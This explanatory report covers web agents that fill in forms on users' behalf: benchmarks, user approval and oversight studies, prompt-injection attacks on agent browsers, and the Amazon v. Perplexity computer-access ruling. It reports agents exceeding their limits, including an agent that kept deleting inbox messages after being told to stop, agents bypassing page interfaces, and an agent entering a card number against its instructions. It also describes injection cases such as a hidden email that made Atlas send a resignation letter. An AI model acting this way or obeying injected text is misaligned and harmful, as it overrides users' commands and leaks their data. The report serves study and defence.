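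Models have since become much better at pointing to the right item on a screen. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill on crowded professional screens. The previous model scored 76.9%. OpenAI lists filling in online forms among the new model's uses but publishes no score for forms alone.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's much harder successor to OSWorld, includes a task in which the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old-fashioned company website. The rules are in a PDF, the receipts are in an email account, the charges are on a bank's website and the employee's details are in an earlier report. A new email can arrive halfway through and change what the employee is claiming for. Claude Opus 4.7 transferred much of the evidence to the form, but it lost track of exact daily allowances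 and attachments before submitting the claim.

Another task is an application for a US student visa document, with the proof of funds missing. The agent should ask the user for it, but some of the weaker agents submitted the application anyway. Agents can make mistakes like these even when they operate the website correctly, and the tenant's insurer would then receive a neatly completed form that contains an error.

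### Where agents stood in late 2026

On OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, according to Yutori. The model behind Operator scored about 31% on the same list. Most scores on the list come from a single run, but this rise is too large to be luck. The best agents now score higher than the 72.4% that people achieved on the original OSWorld tasks.

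Those tasks were short, however, and took a person about two minutes each. The 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and most of them involve more than one application or website. XLANG Lab divided each task into checkpoints, about 27 on average, and scored the final state of the computer in two ways. *RSIAgent* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, sets out the formulas. If sᵢ is the share of the credit, from 0 to 1, that the agent earns on task i out of N tasks, then

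partial score = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

strict score = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

An agent that passes 26 of a task's 27 equally weighted checkpoints earns 0.96 for that task under partial scoring and zero under strict scoring. The results below include figures from *Qwen-CUA* (2026) and from a leaderboard that Steel.dev compiles from developers' announcements and outside tests.

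| Model | Tested by | Partial score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | Its developer | 53.3% | 21.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% (offline tasks only) | Not given |
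| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% (offline tasks only) | Not given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% (modified tasks and grading) | 41.7% (modified tasks and grading) |

The rows are only roughly comparable. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and grading between June and August 2026. OpenAI and Google used the 82 tasks that work without internet access, and Anthropic made its own changes for Fable 5.1. Snorkel AI ran its own tests but helped create the benchmark. Steel.dev's list does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Even so, the best strict score has clearly risen, from about 21% in June to above 30% within months, or above 40% if Anthropic's version counts.

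Claude Opus 5 earned 68% of the available credit but finished only 31% of the tasks. On the tasks it did not finish, it earned an average of 54% of the credit. A developer that publishes only the partial-credit score omits the completion rate, which matters most to someone who wants to delegate a task without supervising it.

Comparing the two scores also shows that Opus 5's errors were concentrated in certain tasks. If it had had an independent 68% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, it would have finished about one task in 30,000. It finished nearly a third of them because it passed every checkpoint on some tasks and missed many on others.

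Whether partial credit or full completion is the more useful score depends on how the work will be used. A half-finished spreadsheet can save a person an hour, so partial credit is a fair measure of its value. An insurance claim with 26 correct entries and a false date is worth much less, and may be worse than no claim at all. The two scores differ even more on some kinds of work. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on researching a topic online and turning it into slides, a document or a spreadsheet. The best agent earned between 35% and 70% of the credit, depending on the scoring method, but fully completed fewer than 3% of the tasks.

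Long tasks are the hardest for agents to finish. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that would take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that would take more than about two and three-quarter hours. Even among tasks that people could do in under half an hour, only 11% were easy for agents, meaning that the average partial score was above 70%.

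### What still goes wrong on websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents handle the kinds of interruptions that are common on real websites. They built ten websites, ran the same 149 tasks on clean and disturbed pages, and counted the checkpoints each agent passed. GPT-5.2 passed 56% of checkpoints on clean pages, 40% when pop-up windows appeared, and 23% when buttons began to require a double click without warning. Computer science students passed every checkpoint in every condition.

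Some of these disturbances were harsher than agents would ordinarily meet, such as a setting in which about a third of actions failed at random, and the models date from 2025. But pop-ups were still a problem in 2026. One task in *OSWorld 2.0* has a hotel booking page with an advertisement that drifts across the screen. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. A model that reasons for longer before each click could even do worse. Pages written deliberately to mislead an agent are a separate danger from these unintended obstacles.

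Agents also struggle with ordinary page controls. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, tested eight agent systems, mostly in late 2025, on tasks that spanned several live websites. Agents scored 0.11 out of 1 on choosing a range of dates and zero on reading a value from a chart or table. The best agent fully completed 8% of the tasks. People completed only 10% within an hour, usually failing because they forgot one of many requirements, so the low totals mainly reflect strict grading. The date result is more informative, because many travel, leave or insurance forms ask for dates.

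Agents are also poor at checking their work. Dong and colleagues sorted the genuine failures in their audit by the earliest decisive mistake and found that bad plans and missed feedback, such as repeating a click that had no effect, were more common than clicks in the wrong place. XLANG Lab found that agents devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from errors and repairing them. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway.

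Agents sometimes bypassed a page's visible interface when it hindered them. XLANG Lab saw this in about a third of 216 runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, for instance when agents used browser functions to extract data that the page did not display. An agent that did this on an insurer's site might skip the page where the tenant is supposed to read the declaration.

Tests on live websites also leave out many of the sites where people most need to fill in forms. Xue and colleagues dropped tasks on sites with strong defences against bots. Xu and colleagues began with 139 popular websites and removed 31 that blocked automated visitors or required a login, which would probably have excluded an insurer's customer account pages.

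## Control: what the user approves and how web pages can misdirect an agent

A user controls an agent to the extent that they can foresee what it will do, approve or refuse the steps that matter, stop it while it works and undo the result. A user can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, the tenant may approve submitting the insurance claim without having foreseen that the agent would choose "burst pipe" as the cause of damage.

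Not every agent is easy to stop. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. They found none for four others that act on their own, and some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents at once. An instruction to stop can also fail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only text for the model to interpret. A limit in the scaffold is firmer because it can block the action itself.

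Whether the user can undo a step depends mainly on the site operator. The tenant can correct any box before submitting the form, but afterwards must ask the insurer to amend or withdraw the claim. The moment just before an action takes effect therefore matters most.

### Five levels of autonomy

The scale from L1 to L5 comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement and names each level after the user's role. Such scales are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment by remote control, and the car industry has a similar one for automated driving.

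| Level | User's role | How the tenant's claim might go | User's means of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The tenant fills in the form and asks for help with single boxes | Directs every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | The tenant and the agent agree a plan and share the work | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks what happened before it picks a cause | Answers questions and requests changes |
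| L4 | Approver | The agent fills in everything and asks only for a password and permission to submit | Approves, rejects or supplies what is missing |
| L5 | Observer | The agent files the claim and the tenant can read a log | Has only an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer could run the same model at L2 for insurance claims and at L5 for collecting weather reports. Feng and colleagues class Operator as L2. Staufer and colleagues place its successor, ChatGPT agent, at L2 to L4 because it needs the user's approval for sensitive operations such as checkout payments. They place Comet at L4 to L5, the highest range in their index, because it proceeds on its own after the user sends a request and offers little chance to intervene. These ratings rest on public documents and demonstrations from 2025,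 not on tests of how the agents behaved.

The levels describe the role a design gives the user, not how well the user performs it. A user whose role is approver but who approves every request without reading it is effectively an observer. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping among the open problems at L4. They also point out that an L4 agent may be about as risky as an L5 agent if the only difference between them is one simple approval.

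One proposal for measuring an agent's level of autonomy is to let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then add help in stages until it reaches a chosen success rate. An outside body could then certify the highest level at which the agent operates. This would show how much human involvement the agent needs, but not whether the person involved would notice a mistake.

### The safeguards at launch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published the day the product launched, describes several safeguards and gives test results for some of them.

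The main one is user confirmation before an action with an outside effect. The model learned to ask in training, so it can fail to do so, and OpenAI measured how often it asked:

confirmation recall = relevant actions before which the agent asked / all relevant actions

ChatGPT agent scored 91.0% for recall. OpenAI believes this understates the agent's performance because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test itself, but it gives no corrected figure. Among actions OpenAI classed as critical, the agent asked for approval 100.0% of the time before financial transactions and changes to permissions, such as who can open a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. Filing an insurance claim might count as a high-stakes message, but the card is unclear on this. The card also omits the number of test cases, so it is hard to tell how reliable the 100.0% scores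 are. Recall also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent could score 100% by asking before every click, which would make it very tiresome to use.

Watch mode pauses the agent on sensitive sites, as Atlas also does. The pause takes effect if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation. This checks that the user is present, which is easier than checking that they are paying attention. Five of the 30 agents in the index offered something similar.

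Operator had users type in their own passwords. This protects the password, but once the tenant has signed in, the agent can do whatever the insurer's site allows a customer to do. OpenAI's Dots can use stored passwords, which is more convenient but removes one of the times when the user had to be present.

OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some tasks altogether, including gambling and transfers between financial accounts. The model refused 97.0% of gambling and other forbidden financial tasks, 98.5% of tasks that invaded privacy, and 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers.

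Two more safeguards operate outside the model. The system blocks some websites associated with harmful or illegal activity, but this does not stop hostile text on a legitimate site. Automated monitors and filters scan for prompt injection, and OpenAI can update them quickly when it learns of a new attack. The card gives no detection rate for them.

The card compares ChatGPT agent with two versions of Operator, one based on GPT-4o and a later one based on o3. Higher scores are better in every row of this table.

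| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when it should | 91.0% | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 89% | 92% | 98% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Did not leak data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Did not fetch and leak other data | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent scored below the o3 version of Operator on four of these five tests, though two of the gaps were two points or less. OpenAI was nevertheless about to offer ChatGPT agent to far more people. The last three rows show scores for the model alone, so the full product, with its monitors and confirmations, presumably did better.

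OpenAI also tested the agent by hand on eight tasks where it was likely to share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because an agent that failed 30% of such tasks would still have about a 6% chance of passing eight in a row.

### Does approval amount to control?

It is tempting to argue that the user approved the step, so the user was in control of it. The argument needs four premises:

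1. The user saw what mattered about the step.
2. The user understood it.
3. The user had time to consider it.
4. The user could refuse.

Suppose the tenant's agent has wrongly given "burst pipe" as the cause of damage. When it reaches the declaration, it asks whether to submit the claim, and the tenant says yes. Nothing looks wrong at this step, because the website is the right one, the tenant does want to claim, and the false answer is on an earlier page.

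*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines approvals with this structure. In its example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so an approval prompt that describes only the next step doesn't tell the user that the file was built from the raw invoices.

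In one study, 80 volunteers each decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They approved 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. A fourth version arranged the same facts around a plain statement of the consequence, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. People who saw this version approved 24%.

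The prompt's contents therefore make a large difference. The gap between the log and the plain statement could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% with the fullest prompt compared with 92% with the ordinary one. In real use, far fewer than half of requests are likely to be unsafe, and users will have less reason to be suspicious than these volunteers had.

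A better prompt would show the tenant the answers the agent chose on its own, next to the tenant's own words: "Cause of damage: burst pipe. You wrote: flood." None of these experiments involved a legal declaration, but the same problem arises whenever the truth of a final statement depends on earlier steps.

#### Seeing an error and recognising it

People often miss an agent's mistakes even when the evidence is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 employees of a large technology company a web agent that displayed its plan, its actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and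 believed it, but the basket held only two.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The groups were small, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable.

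Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found much the same with 36 people supervising a coding agent. The participants readily noticed a fault when a test visibly failed, but they often missed faults that nothing signalled and remained highly confident. "Burst pipe" on the tenant's form is also a fault that nothing signals.

#### Time to decide

Careful approval takes time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the statement of consequences. At 33 seconds each, 18 decisions a day would take about ten minutes. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve each of 18 actions took a little over two minutes, or about eight seconds per action.

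Some people respond by switching the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a technical command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only incidents that went wrong, so they cannot show how often automatic approval leads to harm. But the users' reasons are understandable. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

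#### Freedom to refuse

In Yan's experiment, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants whose approval was required for every action still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the request.

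Yan also tested rules that people set in advance. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions that came up. This group blocked fewer unrequested actions than those who had to approve everything. Yan had assigned later recruits only to this group, so assignment wasn't fully random. Participants reported a high level of control under every arrangement.

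These approvals were not all mistakes, since people may welcome an action they did not request. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 35% let it read private messages. No one's real money or messages were at stake. The more worrying result is that people's sense of control did not reflect how much the agent did beyond its task.

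Outside the laboratory, refusing also means extra work for the user. If the tenant can only submit the claim or cancel it, cancelling means going back through the form by hand, which they wanted to avoid. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which a person approves a whole plan or reviews each proposed change, and one in which an administrator can choose between allowing, warning, requiring an extra check and denying. A "show me the answers first" button on the claim would make it much easier for the tenant to refuse.

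#### What oversight adds

Human oversight seems to help with some manipulative web pages. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did half of a set of 16 tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other half, where they could reject what it did. Working alone, 33% avoided a harmful default setting, such as a box already ticked to share their data, compared with 80% when they supervised Operator. For questions with confusing wording, the figure rose from 45% to 82%.

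Operator was partly responsible for these results, because in an earlier test it had paused to ask the user at both of these points. That suggests a confirmation can work well when it comes at the step where the problem occurs. Oversight helped less with information hidden in the page, which only a third of supervisors caught, and it narrowed people's attention to the path the agent had taken. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people.

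The tenant's approval is good evidence that they wanted to submit a claim, but poor evidence that they vouched for the cause of damage, unless the approval prompt showed them that answer and let them easily change it. Who is liable for the false entry is a separate question.

### Why an agent can mistake a page for its user

Approval is weaker still if the agent has been tricked, because the agent usually describes the step the user is asked to approve. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with secretly compromised agents in nine scenarios, including hiring and handling email. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. One remedy is to take the facts in the approval prompt from a separate record of the agent's actions rather than the agent's own account, as Hossain and colleagues did.

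The usual way to compromise a web agent is prompt injection, in which the agent mistakes text in a page or message for an instruction from its user. Many traditional programs can keep commands and data separate, so a customer's surname in a database never runs as a command. A language model receives the user's request and the page content in the same input and has to infer from wording and context which instructions come from the user. Developers can label page content as untrusted and train the model to treat it that way, which makes mistakes less likely but cannot rule them out.

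An agent has to follow some of the instructions on web pages to do its task. It could not make the claim, for example, if it ignored the insurer's requirements for the date format and a photograph of the damage. But a request for bank details could be a normal part of paying a claim or an attempt at theft. To tell which, the agent has to work out whether the request serves the tenant's purpose.

### What happened in deployed browsers

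Security researchers soon found such weaknesses in products on the market. Staufer and colleagues report that in 2025 researchers showed that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, and that a specially made web address could extract data from services the user had connected. The researchers also found similar problems in Opera Neon, another agent browser.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack the company found in its own tests. The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. Later, the user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the email, follows its instructions and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

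OpenAI found this attack with a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to attack the browser agent. The attacking model proposes text, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including its private reasoning. The attacker can revise and retest the text several times before settling on a final version. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage in finding weaknesses first. Some of the attacks led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps.

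OpenAI then trained the agent on the successful attacks, released the new version to all Atlas users in December 2025 and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It did not publish attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer Atlas became. The company says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

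It also advises users to let the agent work without being signed in where possible, to give it narrow tasks and to review confirmation requests carefully. Narrow tasks and limited access reduce what an attacker can achieve even if the user notices nothing. Careful review is less dependable, because people often approved unsafe requests in the experiments. The tenant has to sign in to the insurer's site, but could sign out of their email account before the agent starts.

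### How much the scaffold matters

The most detailed recent measurements come from Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*; "harness" is their word for the scaffold. They built 505 attack tasks. Some were harmful requests from the user, some were pages with injected instructions and some were pages with a deceptive design. Each had a harmless twin that required the same clicks and typing. If an agent failed at both, Wu and colleagues put this down to inability and left the task out. The attack success rate is therefore

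attack success rate = successful attacks / (successful attacks + successful defences)

In tests of six open-source scaffold configurations with seven models, 33% of attacks succeeded overall. The rate was lower for two commercial agents, at 15% for Gemini Computer Use and 17% for Claude Computer Use. Prompt injection alone succeeded at about the same rates against these two agents, but deceptive pages succeeded more often, at 26% against Gemini and 22% against Claude.

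Both commercial agents ran on smaller models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the companies' strongest models may resist the attacks better. But the attacks followed methods described in earlier research, and an attacker who kept adapting to one product, as OpenAI's attacking model does, would probably succeed more often.

The choice of scaffold had a large effect. With GPT-4o as the model, the Agent-E scaffold resisted 84% of attacks, while Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 43%. Training a model to refuse harmful requests from users did not protect it from harmful instructions on web pages. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out 3% of the harmful user requests, but 36% of the prompt injections against it succeeded.

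Some pages misdirected agents without any injected text. When a form for choosing courses included a credit card box, agents sometimes treated the box as part of the task and filled it in. These attacks often succeeded about as frequently as those with explicit malicious text, possibly because the wording contained nothing suspicious for the model to detect. This is a particular risk in form filling, because an agent told to complete a form has a reason to fill in every box.

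In one test, an agent had to complete a job application that asked for a credit card number at the end. It had instructions not to give out sensitive information and at first left the box empty. But it didn't notice that the site had accepted the application, so it kept refilling the form. After several attempts it decided that the card number must be necessary and entered it, even though the instruction was still in its prompt.

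Wu and colleagues then changed individual parts of the scaffolds to see which ones mattered. Agent-E splits the work between several model roles, and the planning role originally saw only what another role passed on. When they also gave it the user's original request, the share of remaining web-page attacks that it stopped rose from 19% to 44%. Removing a reminder of the user's goal from another scaffold lowered the equivalent figure from 71% to 54%. For the tenant's agent, this would mean comparing each box with the request to file a claim before filling it in.

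Security and usefulness can conflict. Skyvern 2.0 could perform 85% of the tasks but resisted only 58% of attacks across all the models, while Agent-E could perform 61% and resisted 80%. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) measures how several defences affect the completion of 500 ordinary web tasks. Five agents completed an average of 81.7% without any defence and 79.0% with Supervisor, the paper's own defence. Two systems that block individual actions lowered completion by 4 to 12 points in the agents for which the paper gives results. A safety reminder in the prompt barely lowered completion but gave much weaker protection.

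## Access: who enters a website when an agent acts for a user

Suppose the tenant's insurer changes its terms of use to forbid AI agents. The tenant still has an account, a password and a valid claim. If an agent signs in to file that claim, it has the tenant's permission but not the insurer's. The tenant may have broken a contract. Unauthorised access by the agent's developer would be far more serious, because laws against hacking carry criminal penalties.

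The main US law on unauthorized computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on how it applies to AI agents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The judges held that the customer, not the company that built the agent, enters Amazon's website. The ruling depends on the design of one product, Perplexity's Comet browser, and does not settle whether a customer's permission can override a site's refusal.

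### What Amazon objected to

The dispute predates Comet. In November 2024, Perplexity offered "Buy with Pro", which placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Amazon complained that this broke its Prime membership terms and made returns difficult. According to *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written on Amazon's behalf, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled on terms.

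With Comet, released in July 2025, the customer instead signed in to their own Amazon account, and the agent shopped from there. Amazon noticed this in August and asked Perplexity to identify the agent openly instead of letting it pass as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity refused. On 19 August, Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon approached Perplexity's chief executive twice in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued in a California federal court on 4 November 2025. MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025) quotes Amazon's argument that a trespass is no less unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

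Kaba's letter gives several reasons for keeping Comet out. The agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it did not offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details, and researchers had shown that web pages could hijack the agent. Perplexity replied that login details stayed on the user's device and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads", as Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

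Both companies may have a point. An agent that goes straight to a product gives Amazon little chance to show advertising, but Comet did have security problems. Amazon's motives don't decide the legal question, though, because a shop can be entitled to turn someone away even if its reason is selfish.

### The injunction and the appeal

To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or went beyond the access it was allowed, and obtained information as a result. It also had to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon met the loss requirement in the district court, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

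On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026), she reasoned that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On this view, a customer can't give access to a company that the site operator has told to stay out. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*.

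The ban did not take effect because Chesney gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, to intervene, and that court suspended the order on 16 March (Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026) describes a sceptical appeal panel at the hearing on 11 June, where Perplexity compared a request to Comet with a search in any other browser. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. The panel nevertheless set the injunction aside eight weeks later.

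### How the court reached its answer

Judge Milan Smith's opinion held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim. The argument has five steps:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and "whoever" means a person. In law, that includes a company.
2. Comet's assistant is a tool, not a person.
3. To access a computer is to enter the system or some part of it.
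4. The user's browser contacts Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers exchange screenshots and instructions with the user's computer, but they never contact Amazon.
5. Therefore the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help, and Perplexity does not.

The second step, which has received much of the attention, shows that the assistant cannot commit the offence because it is not a person. Perplexity could still have committed the offence by using the assistant, just as a person who breaks in with a lockpick is still a burglar. The argument clears Perplexity only at the fourth step.

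The panel found the clearest technical account in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital rights group, filed jointly with the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations. The brief divides Perplexity's Comet into a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on the company's servers. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. It also stores the cookie, a string of characters that Amazon issues at login to recognise the customer on later visits. Chrome and Firefox handle cookies in the same way.

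Even so, the fourth step can't be a complete test of who enters a website. If a thief remotely takes over someone's laptop and uses it to empty their bank account, only the victim's computer contacts the bank, but nobody would conclude that the victim had accessed the account, because the victim didn't request the transfers. Comet's user supplies both the computer and the request, so the panel did not have to decide which of the two determines access. An agent hijacked by a malicious page is closer to the thief's case, because the user's computer is carrying out a request the user didn't make.

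The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges feared a broader reading could "expose users themselves to criminal liability" for using an AI browser. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

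Amazon had also sued under California's computer crime law, which defines access more widely, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. The panel still rejected the claim because, in its view, the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers or caused the access. This part of the ruling seems weaker. Perplexity's servers choose where to click, and each click on an Amazon page can cause input to Amazon's computers, even though the user's browser delivers that input.

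### The earlier cases

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power ran a website that brought together a person's accounts on several social networks. With its users' consent, it also used their Facebook accounts to send promotional messages. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked it, but Power continued, and the court held Power liable under the CFAA. The court wrote that "technological gamesmanship" does not excuse liability once a site has withdrawn permission.

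In both *Power Ventures* and the Comet case, the customers agreed, the site objected in writing and put up a block, and the company got round it. Judge Chesney's distinction between the customer's permission and Amazon's fits *Power Ventures* well. But the appeal judges read *Power Ventures* as mainly about authorisation. Power had directly caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court had assumed without much discussion that Power was the one accessing Facebook's computers. In the Comet case, the point in dispute was who was accessing Amazon's computers.

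Perplexity could point to *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 decision by a California district court. BrandTotal's browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer, and the judge found that this did not access Facebook's servers. Comet's screenshots similarly record a page that has already arrived. The comparison is weaker when Comet puts something in the basket, because that changes data on Amazon's servers. The panel acknowledged that Comet was more active than BrandTotal's extension, but considered it more important that Perplexity's servers, like BrandTotal's, did not communicate with the website.

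The definition of access in the third step comes from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. Van Buren was a police officer who used his valid database login for an improper purpose. The court held that this did not violate the CFAA, because he had only looked at records that his login allowed him to see. It compared the law to a gate that is either up or down, so if someone may enter an area, their reason for entering does not matter.

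The Ninth Circuit applied the same idea in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a case about a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. A page that anyone can open has no gate, so the court held that visiting it was unlikely to count as access "without authorisation". EFF argued that this covered most of Amazon's site, where anyone can look at products without an account. But an agent must use the customer's account to place an order, and the injunction concerned only the protected areas. The *hiQ* argument would therefore have been much stronger for Comet's product searches than for its purchases.

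### Whose permission counts

The panel decided that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so it did not need to consider whether any access was authorised, and it did not say that a customer's permission is enough. Chesney's view on customer permission could still matter if a court finds in another case that the developer did enter the site.

Each side can make a reasonable argument. The argument for Amazon is that the website is its property, and customers may use it only on its conditions, just as a hotel guest can't use their room key to let in a salesman the hotel has banned. A site operator is also responsible for security across millions of accounts, and an individual customer may not know that a new agent is easy to hijack. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026) reported that Amazon, in its petition for a rehearing, argued more broadly that site operators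 must be able to set terms for powerful and fast-changing agents.

Perplexity argues that customers are entitled to see their own accounts and place orders, and that they use software to do so faster. EFF warned that if site operators could turn their preferences into criminal law, they could forbid password managers or the screen readers that blind people use. Congress had a narrower aim. A 1984 House committee report on the CFAA's predecessor likened the offence to "breaking and entering".

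The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes a similar argument on behalf of journalists and researchers who use automated tools to investigate websites. They may test, for example, whether a housing or job site discriminates by race, and the companies they study have a strong incentive to forbid such investigations.

These examples are good evidence that a broad reading of the CFAA would be harmful, but weaker evidence that site operators should have no say. A screen reader only presents the page to its user, whereas a shopping agent chooses what to do on the page and can be tricked by its content. A legislature could easily treat the two differently, but it is hard to find that distinction in the word "access".

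### Three harder arrangements

#### A browser on the developer's server

If the tenant files the claim through ChatGPT's cloud browser, OpenAI's servers request the insurer's pages, send the answers and stay signed in to the tenant's account, so the fourth step of the court's argument is no longer true. Ropes & Gray warn that a court may reach a different result when an agent communicates directly with another company's servers. But the tenant's request and the form the insurer receives are the same as before.

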